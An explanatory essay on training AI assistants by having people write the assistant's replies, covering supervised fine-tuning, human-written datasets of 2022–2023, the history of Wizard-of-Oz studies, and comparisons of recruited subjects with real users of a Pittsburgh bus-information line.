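# Whether People Playing an AI Assistant Produce Good Examples for Training One

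## What does it mean for a person to play the assistant?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model that its makers have trained further to answer requests instead of just continuing a text. In the first years of such assistants, an important part of this training was copying people. Someone wrote a request, and someone, often the same person, played the assistant, which did not exist yet, by writing the reply it ought to give. The developers then trained the model to produce that reply.

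A typical example comes from *No Robots*, a set of 10,000 human-written examples that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2023. The writer made up a timid, stuttering chatbot called Bunny that is unsure of its answers. The writer then wrote both Bunny's replies and the three questions it was answering, which were when the Library of Alexandria burned down, who founded Coca-Cola, and when the rapper Loyle Carner's first album came out and under what name. Bunny's reply about Coca-Cola is "D-don't quote me on this, but I- it might be John Pemberton." The writer already had the answer, so presumably nobody in this exchange wanted to know who founded Coca-Cola. The hesitation is part of the character the writer made up.

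A *demonstration* is a request paired with an answer that the model learns to reproduce. A *labeller* is a person whom a developer pays to write or judge demonstrations. What a model learns from demonstrations depends on how the training works.

### What the training copies

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. This makes it good at continuing documents, but not necessarily helpful.

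People who used OpenAI's GPT-3, a model of this kind, adapted to it by typing the start of a document that would plausibly go on to contain what they wanted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, includes an illustrative GPT-3 request that starts a list of baby names for a boy with Alfred and Theo and leaves the third place empty. With InstructGPT, a user could ask for a list of ideas directly.

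*Supervised fine-tuning* is what got the model from the first behaviour to the second. It is further training of a language model to imitate demonstrations. The developer collects $N$ requests $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with their written answers $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, $\theta$, to make this quantity (the *loss*) as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

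Here $p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model assigns to the whole written answer given the request, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the request and the tokens before it. The loss is the negative log of this probability, averaged over the requests collected. Each term in the average is zero if the model is certain to produce exactly what the labeller wrote, and grows as that answer becomes less likely.

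This formula doesn't measure whether an answer is good. Suppose the same question goes to many writers, and 70% of them give answer A while 30% give answer B. The average loss on that question is $-(0.7 \log p(A) + 0.3 \log p(B))$. A model that answers A 70% of the time gets a loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms), the lowest possible. If A is correct and B is a common mistake, a model that answers A 90% of the time would be a better assistant than the writers were, but its loss is higher, at 0.76. Training would push it back towards making the mistake as often as the writers did.

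The general statement is a standard identity. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the share of writers who give answer $y$ to request $x$. Then

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x)\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first term on the right, the entropy, reflects how much the writers differ from one another, and training does not change it. The second term measures the gap between the writers and the model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the writers'. The loss is therefore lowest for a model that behaves as the writers did on the requests collected, making the same errors in the same proportions.

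This describes what would minimise the loss, but training does not always produce it. Most requests in a dataset have a single answer, so the model has to infer how writers' answers would vary from similar cases. Developers also don't simply minimise the loss. Ouyang and colleagues went through their demonstrations 16 times. The loss on demonstrations held back from training began to worsen after the first pass, but human ratings of the model's answers improved with more passes. They chose their final model by its score from a second model, trained to predict which answers labellers prefer, rather than by the loss. On requests unlike anything in the dataset, the loss does not directly constrain the model, and its answers depend on how it generalises.

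InstructGPT and ChatGPT both went through a later stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores given to its own outputs instead of on written answers to copy. This stage can in principle make a model better than the people who wrote its example answers, while supervised fine-tuning alone provides no signal for improving on them.

### Two places where people enter

For a large dataset the same loss can take a form that separates the contributions of the people involved:

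$$L(\theta) = \sum_x d(x) \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

The new symbol, $d(x)$, is the share of the collection that request $x$ makes up. Whoever wrote or gathered the requests determined $d$, and whoever wrote the answers determined $q$. The people who will eventually use the assistant are represented only to the extent that $d$ and $q$ happen to reflect them.

*Request validity* concerns $d$ and is how closely the requests in a dataset match those of real users, meaning people with a purpose of their own. *Answer validity* concerns $q$ and is how closely the answers match what the assistant ought to say.

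A mismatch in $d$ matters more when the model has limited capacity and data. With unlimited amounts of both, a model could match the writers on every request in the collection, however rare, and only requests missing from the collection would cause harm. Real models have limited amounts of both, so the proportions of requests also matter. If a kind of request makes up 1% of the collection and 20% of actual use, mistakes on it add almost nothing to the training loss even though they annoy users a great deal.

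Either kind of validity can fail while the other holds. Suppose a real user sincerely asks whether they will need an umbrella in Leeds this afternoon, and a careful labeller looks up the forecast and writes that rain will start at about three. The answer is true and useful, but it is a bad training example if the assistant has no access to forecasts, because the model learns to make them up. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the guidelines given to volunteers on OpenAssistant, an open project to build such a dataset. They tell writers not to supply information the assistant cannot access, and give the current weather as an example.

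A labeller with a quota to fill might invent a request for a limerick comparing the climates of Mars and Venus and answer it flawlessly. The assistant should give that same answer. But if the dataset is full of requests that hardly anyone makes, the model is trained on excellent examples of the wrong tasks.

The umbrella case also shows that answer validity differs from correctness. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) listed as a limitation that supervised training misleads the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows rather than what the human demonstrator knows.

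A real request does not settle what a valid answer is, either. When InstructGPT's labellers answered requests from OpenAI's customers, they had to guess the intent from the text alone, and Ouyang and colleagues note that the guess could differ from what the customer meant. OpenAI asked labellers to skip requests where the task was very unclear. This was sensible for the quality of the answers, but it also changed the mix of requests by removing confused and half-finished ones.

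### Ecological validity

Psychologists have long had a version of the worry about requests, which they discuss under the term *ecological validity*. The term now commonly means, roughly, how far a study's findings or data hold in the natural setting they are supposed to represent. It originally meant something else, and some psychologists want to drop it.

Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) trace the history of the term "ecological validity" in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined it for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses, such as stimulation of the retina, and the object in the environment that the cue indicates. It described the organism's surroundings, not how lifelike an experiment was. Brunswik used a separate term, *representative design*, for the idea that experimenters should sample tasks and situations from a stated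 "target ecology", just as they sample subjects from a stated population. Later writers conflated the two. In 1977, Urie Bronfenbrenner defined ecological validity as the extent to which the environment that subjects experience has the properties the investigator supposes it to have. By that definition, a laboratory room is a valid place to study how children react to a strange situation, but a poor place to study how they behave at home.

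Holleman and colleagues complain that most researchers who use the term now have none of these definitions in mind. These researchers call an experiment artificial, or unlike the "real world", without specifying what the natural version would be. Edward Thorndike faced a similar objection at the end of the nineteenth century, when he studied learning in cats by shutting them in boxes with a latch to work out. A critic named Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had called the boxes unnatural without pointing to anything concrete that made them unfit. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike. They want researchers to stop appealing to the real world and to state the context they care about, even if that means studying attention while baking a cake and attention in a waiting room before making claims about attention in general.

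This seems right, and it is a fairly easy demand to meet for AI assistants. "What real users ask" is vague, but a developer can be specific by comparing a set of invented requests with what the paying customers of a given product typed into it in a given month.

De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, do keep the term, but the procedure they recommend starts by naming a population of users and a task those users need help with. They list five ways in which datasets of their time fell short:

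- synthetic language
- artificial tasks
- contributors who are not prospective users
- scripts or priming that steer what contributors write
- conversations cut down to a single turn

People play the assistant because training data should come from conditions like those in which the system will be used, and those conditions don't exist until someone has built and deployed it. Having a person stand in for the missing system gets around this problem, as in the Wizard-of-Oz studies from which the practice descends.

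Both of Brunswik's ideas apply to requests. Request validity more or less requires representative design. His original notion of a cue is a useful analogy, because the words a user types are a cue to a need that the assistant can't observe directly, and an invented request has no such need behind it.

Researchers can sample requests from real users, but there is no population of ideal assistants from which to sample replies. A labeller may write what a helpful person would say, and the answer may still be wrong for a machine. Somebody has to choose a standard for what the assistant ought to say, and OpenAI's own standard changed during the InstructGPT project. Labellers producing training data had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations OpenAI reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were, as Ouyang and colleagues put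 it, "what we really care about". The same answer to a risky question could therefore count as a good demonstration in training and a bad output in evaluation.

### Who wrote what in 2022 and 2023

The well-known human-written datasets of this period include those for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, OpenAssistant, *No Robots*, and Dolly, which the software company Databricks had its employees write in 2023. The five projects divided the work in different ways.

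| Dataset | Who wrote the requests | Who wrote the answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Labellers (11,295 of the training requests) and OpenAI's customers (1,430) | Labellers | Ouyang and colleagues |
| First ChatGPT (2022) | Trainers playing the user; also the InstructGPT requests | Trainers playing the assistant, with model-written suggestions to draw on; also the InstructGPT answers | OpenAI |
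| Dolly (2023) | Employees | Employees, either the one who wrote the request or a colleague | Databricks |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteers | Volunteers, as a separate task | Kilcher and colleagues |
| No Robots (2023) | Annotators | Annotators | Hugging Face |

InstructGPT's labellers were a team of about 40 contractors. OpenAI needed them to invent requests because customers rarely sent GPT-3 anything that looked like an instruction. Some requests were arbitrary tasks the labellers thought up. Others were based on use cases people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. To keep the applicants anonymous, one labeller turned the applications into vague high-level tasks, and other labellers then wrote requests to fit them. Labellers also wrote instructions with several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets and their labels.

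That last kind makes the labellers' share in the table look larger than it was. Labellers wrote 89% of the requests used for supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI generated many training examples from a single instruction by showing different subsets of the worked cases. The lengths fit this explanation. Labellers' requests averaged 437 tokens and the answers to them 38, while customers' requests averaged 153 and the answers to them 88. Labellers must therefore have come up with well under 11,295 separate instructions.

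The labellers' share also fell at each later stage. They wrote about 20% of the requests for training the model that scores answers, and none of those for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had released a first InstructGPT model in early 2021, trained on the labellers' requests, and once customers were typing instructions into it there was much less need to make them up. (These customers were using the Playground, a page for trying models out, so even their requests did not come from finished products.)

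ChatGPT's trainers went furthest in playing both parts, since each wrote whole conversations. A trainer who also plays the user knows what the user means, an advantage no deployed assistant has. OpenAssistant was closer to the real situation because its software split conversations into single steps and distributed them among more than 13,500 volunteers, so whoever wrote a reply normally had only the text to go on. Writing requests was more popular than writing replies, so the organisers held a lottery to decide which requests would get answers, and 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations consist of one request with no reply.

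In the Dolly project, the questions in the data depended partly on what employees could answer. Halfway through, Databricks let employees answer questions from colleagues, provided that they rephrased the question and chose only ones they could reasonably be expected to get right, which kept hard questions from entering the data this way. The writers were also a narrow group. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company's chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, conceded that the sample was biased. It drew on close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries, but they were mostly male, with "very few doctors, very few musicians". OpenAssistant's volunteers were similarly narrow, as 89.1% identified as male and their median age was 26.

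The term "human-written" also needs some qualification. ChatGPT's trainers could see model-written suggestions, and the post gives no figure for how much of that text ended up in their answers. Databricks told its employees not to use generative AI. OpenAssistant includes 8,576 openly synthetic messages among its 161,443, but it banned contributors caught pasting in replies from ChatGPT. One of its filters removed messages with phrases such as "as a large language model". Yet its guidelines told volunteers answering medical or legal questions to make sure the user knew that, as a language model, the assistant could be wrong, so a volunteer who followed them closely would have written much like the messages the filter was meant to remove.

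The annotators for *No Robots* invented the individual requests, including the ones about Bunny and Coca-Cola, but Hugging Face modelled the dataset on InstructGPT's. Its mix of categories almost exactly matches the one Ouyang and colleagues reported for requests submitted through OpenAI's programming interface: both have 45.6% generation, 12.4% open question answering and 11.2% brainstorming. The share of each kind of task therefore reflects what one company's customers were trying out before early 2022. Who the annotators were is unknown, because Hugging Face left that part of the dataset's page blank.

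## What was the Wizard-of-Oz method for?

The 2022 and 2023 datasets were collected to give a model answers to copy. Most earlier Wizard-of-Oz studies were meant to find out what people would type or say to a machine that took instructions in English. The researchers hadn't built the machine yet, so someone hid in another room and played it. The wizard's replies kept the conversation going, and afterward the researchers worked mostly from what the users had typed or said.

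### Early stand-ins for computers

In the 1960s, before the method was called Wizard of Oz, the design researcher Nigel Cross studied computer-aided design with "simulated" systems. The user sat at a console, and human operators at the other end answered with text and drawings over closed-circuit television. Cross reasoned that, since the user sees only the console, "one may as well fill the black box with people as with machinery". He could simulate a different machine just by giving the operators different rules.

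Pettersson and Wik (2014), in *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud*, describe two cases from the 1970s. Erdmann and Neal tested an airline ticket machine in which a hidden person communicated with the booking system. Malhotra let people ask a supposedly perfect question-answering system management questions in English. The experimenter read each question and composed an answer from a database and personal knowledge. Few of the subjects suspected this until Malhotra told them. He found that they typed informal English, much closer to speech than to prose.

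A simulation could also show whether a machine was worth building. Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983), working at IBM, tested whether people could write letters with a typewriter that took dictation imperfectly. Subjects spoke into a microphone, and a typist in the next room typed what they said. In some conditions the "typewriter" had a vocabulary of only 1,000 or 5,000 words and showed a row of Xs in place of any other word, and in others its vocabulary was unlimited. Some subjects had to pause between words, while others could speak continuously. Some versions were at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users. The most useful finding was that a machine might not need to follow continuous speech if it had a large vocabulary and its users paused between words.

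The typist in this study had an unusually easy role because a transcript has a right answer. The typist could fail only by typing the wrong words or typing too slowly. A later partial replication, *Listening typewriter simulation studies*, replaced the ordinary keyboard with a machine shorthand system. Unlike this typist, a wizard who plays an assistant also has to decide what to reply.

### Kelley's calendar program

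Randy Ford ran an "experimenter in the loop" study in the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis's communication research laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. The study used CHECKBOOK, a program for managing a chequebook. When the program could not handle a sentence, it prompted the user to rephrase, and Ford revised the program after the session. J. F. Kelley, a doctoral student in the same laboratory, began calling such studies "Wizard of Oz" around 1980. Kelley (2018) recalls in *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)* that a real curtain hid him from his subjects.

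His program, CAL, kept a person's appointments and accepted typed English. Designers of such programs normally began with a model of the language they expected. Kelley, in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* (1984), calls this the "armchair" method, and describes building CAL from what users typed instead:

1. He interviewed 23 business professionals about how they kept their calendars. Some flatly refused to think about when a future appointment would end, so he had to give up the assumption that every appointment needs an ending time.
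2. He wrote the functions that stored and changed appointments, without any language processing.
3. People typed to what they took to be a working program, while Kelley did all the understanding and answering himself.
4. He used what they had typed to write a first language processor. It looked for known words and phrases and did not try to parse sentences.
5. Fifteen people used this program, one per session, and Kelley stepped in whenever it failed. After each session he extended the dictionaries and the code to cover what that person had typed. He also re-ran a collection of difficult inputs from earlier sessions to check that the changes had broken nothing.
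6. Six new people used the program with no wizard behind it and no changes between sessions.

In the fifth step, the wizard gradually made himself unnecessary. The first person used 55 different words, all new to the dictionary. The second used 40, of which 22 were new. After about ten sessions, hardly any new words appeared.

Kelley later summed up the result as better than 90% recognition after only 16 trials. The 1984 paper gives a range of 86% to 97%, depending on what counts as a failure. The six people in the final test stored 87 appointments. CAL stored three of them incorrectly, all because one person typed times like "630" without a colon. Counting only those three as failures gives 97%. Adding two errors that the user noticed and fixed gives 94%, and adding two appointments that CAL gave up on gives 92%. Adding five more that CAL got right only after a clarifying exchange gives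 86%, but Kelley doubted that these were errors, since a competent human secretary would have asked too.

CAL did this well because Kelley let users decide what counted as correct English. Some people typed times with a semicolon because the colon needed the Shift key, so CAL accepted semicolons. It also accepted a lower-case L for the figure 1, a habit from typewriters that had no 1. A designer working without users would probably not have thought of both. Good, Whiteside and colleagues applied the same procedure to electronic mail, explicitly aiming for software that accepted most of what novices spontaneously typed.

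The narrow domain of this work matters for what came later. Kelley points out that a grammar built this way does not carry over to other subjects. People soon run out of new ways to book a dentist appointment, but there is no reason to expect ten sessions, or even ten thousand, to cover everything people will ask a general-purpose assistant.

The program's replies also affected the users' language. Seven participants told Kelley they had modelled parts of their typing on CAL's phrasing. So even a researcher who wants only the requests has to be careful with the answers, because the next request depends on them.

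### Do people talk differently to a machine?

Kelley was surprised that his users' vocabulary levelled off so quickly, because an earlier study of people solving problems together had found much less overlap in their words. One of his explanations was that people avoid uncommon words when they think they are talking to a machine.

Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg made this idea the main argument for the method in *Wizard of Oz Studies* (1993). Speakers adapt to whoever they are addressing. Children seem to do this by the age of four, and adults speak differently to children and to foreigners. We should expect people to adapt to computers too, so conversations between people are an unreliable guide to how anyone will address a machine. Studying people with existing programs doesn't solve the problem, because users adapt to those programs' limits, and the designer wants to know what they would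 say to a better one. The remaining option is to have people talk to a person they believe is a better program.

The argument depends on whether the adaptation is real and how large it is. Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems*, compared 100 human-to-human flight enquiries with 100 simulated ones in which subjects concluded they were talking to a computer. The two sets differed significantly, and the simulated enquiries were generally easier for a computer to analyse.

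Moore and Browning (1992) made a more natural comparison in *Results of an Exercise to Collect 'Genuine' Spoken Enquiries Using WOZ Techniques*. They offered staff at Britain's Defence Research Agency a telephone service for planning car journeys, and advertised two numbers without explaining how they differed. The same operator answered both lines, using a commercial route-planning program, but on one line a device made the operator's voice sound robotic and doubled. Operators who heard themselves through the device drifted into a near monotone, which made the voice more machine-like.

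In the main phase, 31 people reached the "machine" and 13 reached the human. Calls to the machine lasted two to three minutes, compared with about four for the human, and callers strayed from the subject less. In an earlier pilot, callers also used fewer words per turn with the machine. Dahlbäck and colleagues had wondered whether users would feel any need to be polite to a computer. The pilot's callers seemed more polite to the machine than to the human operator.

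These callers had real journeys to plan, which is rare in this literature, but the comparison has two confounds. About a quarter of those who reached the robotic voice in the main phase hung up without speaking, so the ones who stayed were probably more comfortable with machines than the average caller. The voice also differed, and a caller might speak briefly because it sounds odd, whether they believe a person or a machine is producing it.

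Amalberti, Carbonell and Falzon (1993), in *User representations of computer systems in human-computer speech interaction*, isolated the effect of believing that one is talking to a computer. Two groups of six people asked a remote "travel agent" about flights, in three sessions a week apart. Both groups spoke to the same experimenter under identical conditions, but one group thought it was a computer and the other knew it was a person. The computer group controlled and simplified its language more. It also produced more utterances, but the groups did not differ significantly on most structural and pragmatic features of language. Both groups became more concise with practice. The group talking to a person also changed its problem-solving strategy over the sessions, while the computer group kept the same one.

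This weakens the argument for the method only a little. With six people in each group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.8 standard deviations, which is enormous for a habit of speech, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects. Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that people speak more simply to something they think is a machine, but they don't show how much else about their language changes. Questions that people had asked each other would therefore probably differ from questions for an assistant in at least that respect.

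Dahlbäck and colleagues also acknowledged their method's limits. Their subjects "are not real users", and were pretending to want the information they asked for. They thought this mattered little for things speakers do without conscious control, such as choosing pronouns, but more for users' goals and plans. Someone who is only pretending to buy a holiday in Greece wants to finish the task, so they may not look into the alternatives as a real buyer would. By its defenders' own account, then, the method was better at showing how people phrase requests than which requests they would make.

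### The rules for a good simulation

Fraser and Gilbert (1991), in *Simulating speech systems*, reviewed the technique and proposed a general methodology for it. *Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook on spoken-language systems that cites their review, sets three conditions for a simulation to be useful:

- A person must be able to do the machine's job in a realistic time. This rules out an unconstrained simulation of a system that has to search through a lot of data.
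- The researcher must be able to specify in detail how the future system will behave, so that the wizard can imitate it.
- The subject must go on believing in the machine. The wizard's voice therefore has to sound slightly unnatural, and the wizard may use only knowledge that a computer would be likely to have.

The second condition is awkward because people often run these studies to find out how the system should behave. The handbook's solution is to work in phases. In the first, the wizard acts more or less as a normal person would. The researcher uses the results to draft a specification, which limits what the wizard may understand and say in the next phase.

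Wizards find it hard to keep within such limits. If the planned system will recognise 95% of the words in its vocabulary, the wizard has to misunderstand a random 5% of those words despite hearing them clearly, which the handbook calls "an almost impossible task". It suggests setting a tolerable margin of error, checking the dialogues afterwards and discarding those in which the wizard understood too much.

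Dahlbäck and colleagues chose not to impose such limits on their wizards. They thought that nobody could predict with much certainty what future systems would be able to do, and that people are very bad at consistently pretending to understand less than they do.

OpenAssistant later gave its volunteers much the same rule about knowledge, but for a different reason. A wizard who knew too much might make the subject suspicious, and the researcher could drop that session. In a demonstration, the same mistake harms what the model learns, as with the forecast for Leeds.

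### What wizards did in practice

Playing a computer is hard because computers reply quickly and never misspell a word, so Dahlbäck and colleagues built tools for their wizards. For a simulated travel agency covering the Greek islands, the wizard picked replies from menus that held about 40 pages' worth of prepared text. The wizard could send "Wait..." with a single command while looking for the right passage. Some of their simulations needed 20 to 40 pilot sessions before the team was satisfied.

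Wizards had the most trouble with systems that gave advice. They found it difficult to give the same answer to similar questions from different users, or even from the same user. Of the systems in these early studies, an adviser is probably closest to a modern assistant.

Later researchers were often less careful, or at least reported less. Riek (2012) reviewed 54 Wizard-of-Oz experiments with robots from 2001 to 2011. Researchers constrained what the wizard could produce in 90.7% of them, but what the wizard could recognise in only 11%. Most of these robots were therefore limited to a machine's actions but could understand what people wanted as well as a human could. Only 5.4% of the papers reported training the wizard, and only two (3.7%) reported measuring the wizard's errors. Fewer than a quarter used the method iteratively, as Kelley had.

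Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves filmed themselves doing this work for *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (2020). They asked 21 people to give spoken commands to a robot vacuum cleaner in a chemistry laboratory. One researcher explained the tasks. The wizard sat in plain view, posing as an observer, and controlled the robot's voice from a laptop and its movements from a tablet.

The team's script could not cover everything people said, so they made up some of the rules for the robot's behaviour during the study. For example, their list of valid commands did not include "move". When one participant used the word, the wizard decided on the spot to accept it, wrote the decision on a sticky note, and accepted it from everyone afterwards.

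In another session, a participant stopped the robot and said they were going to direct it to a new area to clean. The wizard had been about to have the robot say it would return to its base, and had about a second to find another reply. Under the script, the robot was supposed to ask where to clean if a request didn't name a place. The wizard instead picked "Sorry, I don't understand your request". The participant tried again, saying there was another area to clean, and this time the robot asked where.

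The slip did no harm to that study, because the researchers wanted to hear as many ways of commanding a robot as possible and the mistake got them another one. If someone had trained a model on the wizard's replies, those few seconds would have supplied two contradictory demonstrations, one teaching it to refuse a request it could have handled.

### When the replies became the data

For most of the method's history, this problem did not arise because engineers wrote the machine's replies separately, as templates or program code. The hard part was understanding the user, so they needed to collect users' language. A few researchers in the 2000s, however, studied wizards' own strategies to teach them to a program. Such a program learned which kind of move to make next, such as asking a question or showing results, but generally not the wording.

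This changed in the mid-2010s, when neural networks trained on example replies became able to generate new ones word by word. In 2015 two Google researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, trained a network on chat logs from a computer helpdesk. The network learned to copy the replies of the helpdesk staff, although the staff weren't playing a machine.

Researchers soon began training systems on wizards' replies too. In 2016 Tsung-Hsien Wen and colleagues at the University of Cambridge used 676 conversations written by online workers to build a system for finding restaurants. Some workers played a customer with an assigned task, and others played the system, with a table of restaurants to search. The researchers trained a network to produce the wizard's next reply given the conversation so far, using placeholders for details such as restaurant names. This is essentially supervised fine-tuning,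 except that the network had no earlier training on a huge body of text. In 2018 MultiWOZ extended the approach to about 10,000 conversations. De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning criticized datasets of this generation in 2020.

The practice kept its name, but the wizard's job had changed. A clumsy reply did Kelley little harm as long as the user kept typing, and he could correct the program afterwards. In the Cambridge data, every clumsy reply was an example for the model to imitate. Measuring wizard error, which almost none of the papers in Riek's review reported doing, had become a check on the quality of the training data.

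The Cambridge team also made consistency harder. So that workers didn't have to wait for one another, each person read the conversation so far, added one turn and left. Each reply in a conversation could therefore come from a different wizard. Dahlbäck and colleagues had struggled to get even one wizard to answer similar questions in the same way. OpenAssistant later divided its conversations similarly among thousands of volunteers and asked them for advice on almost anything.

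## Do people given a task behave like people who have a need?

Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg suspected that pretending to want a holiday would distort people's goals more than it would distort their phrasing. Testing this requires a system with both real users and *recruited subjects*, who use it because someone asked or paid them to carry out a task. Wizard-of-Oz studies normally have no real users, but a telephone line in Pittsburgh eventually had both groups.

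### One bus line, two kinds of caller

From March 2005, people who called Pittsburgh's transit authority after hours reached Let's Go, a Carnegie Mellon University program that gave bus times by voice. By 2007 it opened with "What can I do for you?" and then asked for any missing details, such as the starting point, destination or time. After each answer, it repeated what it had heard and asked if that was right. No person played the system's part, so any difference between two sets of calls came from the callers and their circumstances.

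*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compares 102 usable laboratory dialogues with 200 calls that the public made over four days. To make their laboratory calls typical of the field, the researchers first reviewed 15 published experiments. All but one set subjects fixed tasks, most recruited students or colleagues, and only one used a market research company to find potential users. The researchers followed the majority. They brought 39 people from the University of Pittsburgh to a laboratory, where each practised with the system for two minutes and then made three calls on a landline. Each call was about an assigned journey, such as getting from the university to downtown before 7 p.m. The researchers showed the places on maps and the times as pictures, so that subjects would have to find their own words.

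The system reached a result in 80.7% of the recruits' calls and 67% of real users' calls. The recruits also used more words per turn, took more turns and spoke faster. Real users more often interrupted the system, asked for help and used the phone's keys. Ai and colleagues suggest that the recruits were more patient and tried harder to finish.

The gap in completion is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Treating the calls as independent gives a 95% interval of about 4 to 24 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because each recruit supplied up to three calls. Completion is also a generous measure. Raux, Bohus and colleagues explain in *Doing Research on a Deployed Spoken Dialogue System* that a call counts as complete once the program has enough information to look up a bus or to say that it doesn't cover the request. When they checked some of the public's completed calls against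 the recordings, only 79% had succeeded.

They also found that in about 10% of calls the caller never took a turn. Ai and colleagues' 200 calls are roughly four days of the line's normal traffic, so they probably include some of these silent calls. Removing 20 of them would raise the real users' completion rate to about 74% and more than halve the gap. It is useful for a designer to know that some people hang up on hearing a machine, but those calls aren't evidence that people with a need are worse at getting an answer.

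The two groups differed in their circumstances as well as their motives. In 20% of the real calls, the first "utterance" was only background noise, compared with 2% in the laboratory. Ai and colleagues mention that real users may have been standing in the street or worrying about missing a bus, either of which could explain their slower speech. The recruits were native English speakers at a university, while the real users were anyone who called, and some had probably used the line before. The study therefore measures the overall difference between a standard experiment and real use. Researchers need that measurement to decide whether to trust laboratory data, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having a need.

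Most real users answered "What can I do for you?" with a route number, while recruits often began with a place, a difference that noise can't easily explain. Two years earlier, Raux and colleagues had tried the question "What bus information are you looking for?" and many callers just gave a route number. Many real users already knew which bus they wanted and were only asking when it would come, whereas the assigned tasks were all about getting from one place to another. The maps stopped recruits from copying the researchers' words, but the tasks still reflected the researchers' idea of what a caller wants. Recruiting more people wouldn't have helped, since they would have asked about the same journeys.

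Ai and colleagues sorted the turns into kinds of act, such as giving information or answering yes or no, and concluded that the structure of the dialogues did not differ between recruits and real users. They inferred that a *user simulator*, a program that plays the user, might learn about equally well from either group if it only had to choose between such acts. This seems a bit generous. Recruits gave significantly more yes-or-no answers, and real users produced significantly more turns that fitted no category, although both groups gave information about equally often. The sorting also relied on automatic speech recognition, which could hide differences. In the line's first month, the recogniser's average word error rate (roughly, the share of words it got wrong) was 64%.

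Ai and colleagues were more cautious about the details of behaviour. They thought that simulators trained on recruits might be inadequate for studying interruptions, for example. Real users who keep interrupting need shorter help messages than recruits who listen patiently. The Let's Go program used to say "Sorry, I didn't catch that" before offering help, and callers from the public would cut in right after the apology and miss the help. Early in 2006 the team dropped the apology, shortened the messages and added specific ones, such as asking the caller to go somewhere quiet. After these changes, when the program failed to understand a caller, it understood their next utterance 24.1% of the time, up from 19.8%.

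*Evaluation of a spoken dialogue system with usability tests and long-term pilot* (Turunen, Hakulinen and Kainulainen, 2006) compared usability tests of another spoken bus timetable with 30 months of real use. It too found highly significant differences in interruptions and requests for help. The rates of explicit requests to quit were 65% and 3%. Real use in the initial period also differed significantly from later use, so even a perfect recruit who was new to the system would resemble only a first-time user.

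### Which system is best?

Researchers often just want to know which of several designs works best. If every system did worse with real callers by the same amount, laboratory tests would still pick the right one. In 2010 four teams built programs for the Pittsburgh line, and *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, by Black, Burger and colleagues, compared how the programs did in a controlled test and with the public.

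In the controlled test, callers worked through assigned scenarios, again presented mostly as pictures. The callers were mainly speech researchers from around the world, and most didn't know Pittsburgh. The organisers dropped the weakest system and put the other three on the public line for 14 days each in July and August 2010. This time they judged success by hand, and a call was successful only if the caller got correct information.

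| System | Completion, controlled test | Completion, real callers | Word error rate, controlled test | Word error rate, real callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

System 3 won the controlled test by almost 15 points, but its score fell by almost 25 points with real callers. System 4's score barely changed, and it scored highest with real callers. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, since System 3's lead over System 4 in the controlled test and System 4's lead with the public were each about two and a half times their standard error. Someone choosing a program for the bus line from the controlled test alone would have picked the wrong one.

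Black and colleagues attribute much of the change to speech recognition, which depended on how each program ran the conversation. System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time. System 3 gave callers more freedom and confirmed what it had heard less often, which made its calls the shortest. Black and colleagues suggest that the researchers who called in the controlled test may have spoken much the same way however they were prompted, so System 3's looser style did little harm. With real callers, its word error rate rose by half, and because it confirmed less often, more of the errors presumably went uncorrected. In the controlled test, System 3 was right every time it told a caller that it had no bus for them. With the public, it gave that answer in 30% of calls and was wrong in about 60% of those.

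The controlled callers behaved much like the recruits in the earlier study. With all three systems, their calls lasted longer and their turns contained more words than those of real callers. Again, though, the groups differed in more than their need for a bus, because the controlled callers were speech researchers on decent phone lines and the real callers were ordinary people on the street. Some of the "failures" with real callers may also not have been failures. Black and colleagues counted a call as unsuccessful if the caller hung up before getting an answer, but a real caller might hang up because the bus has arrived, which can't happen in a controlled test.

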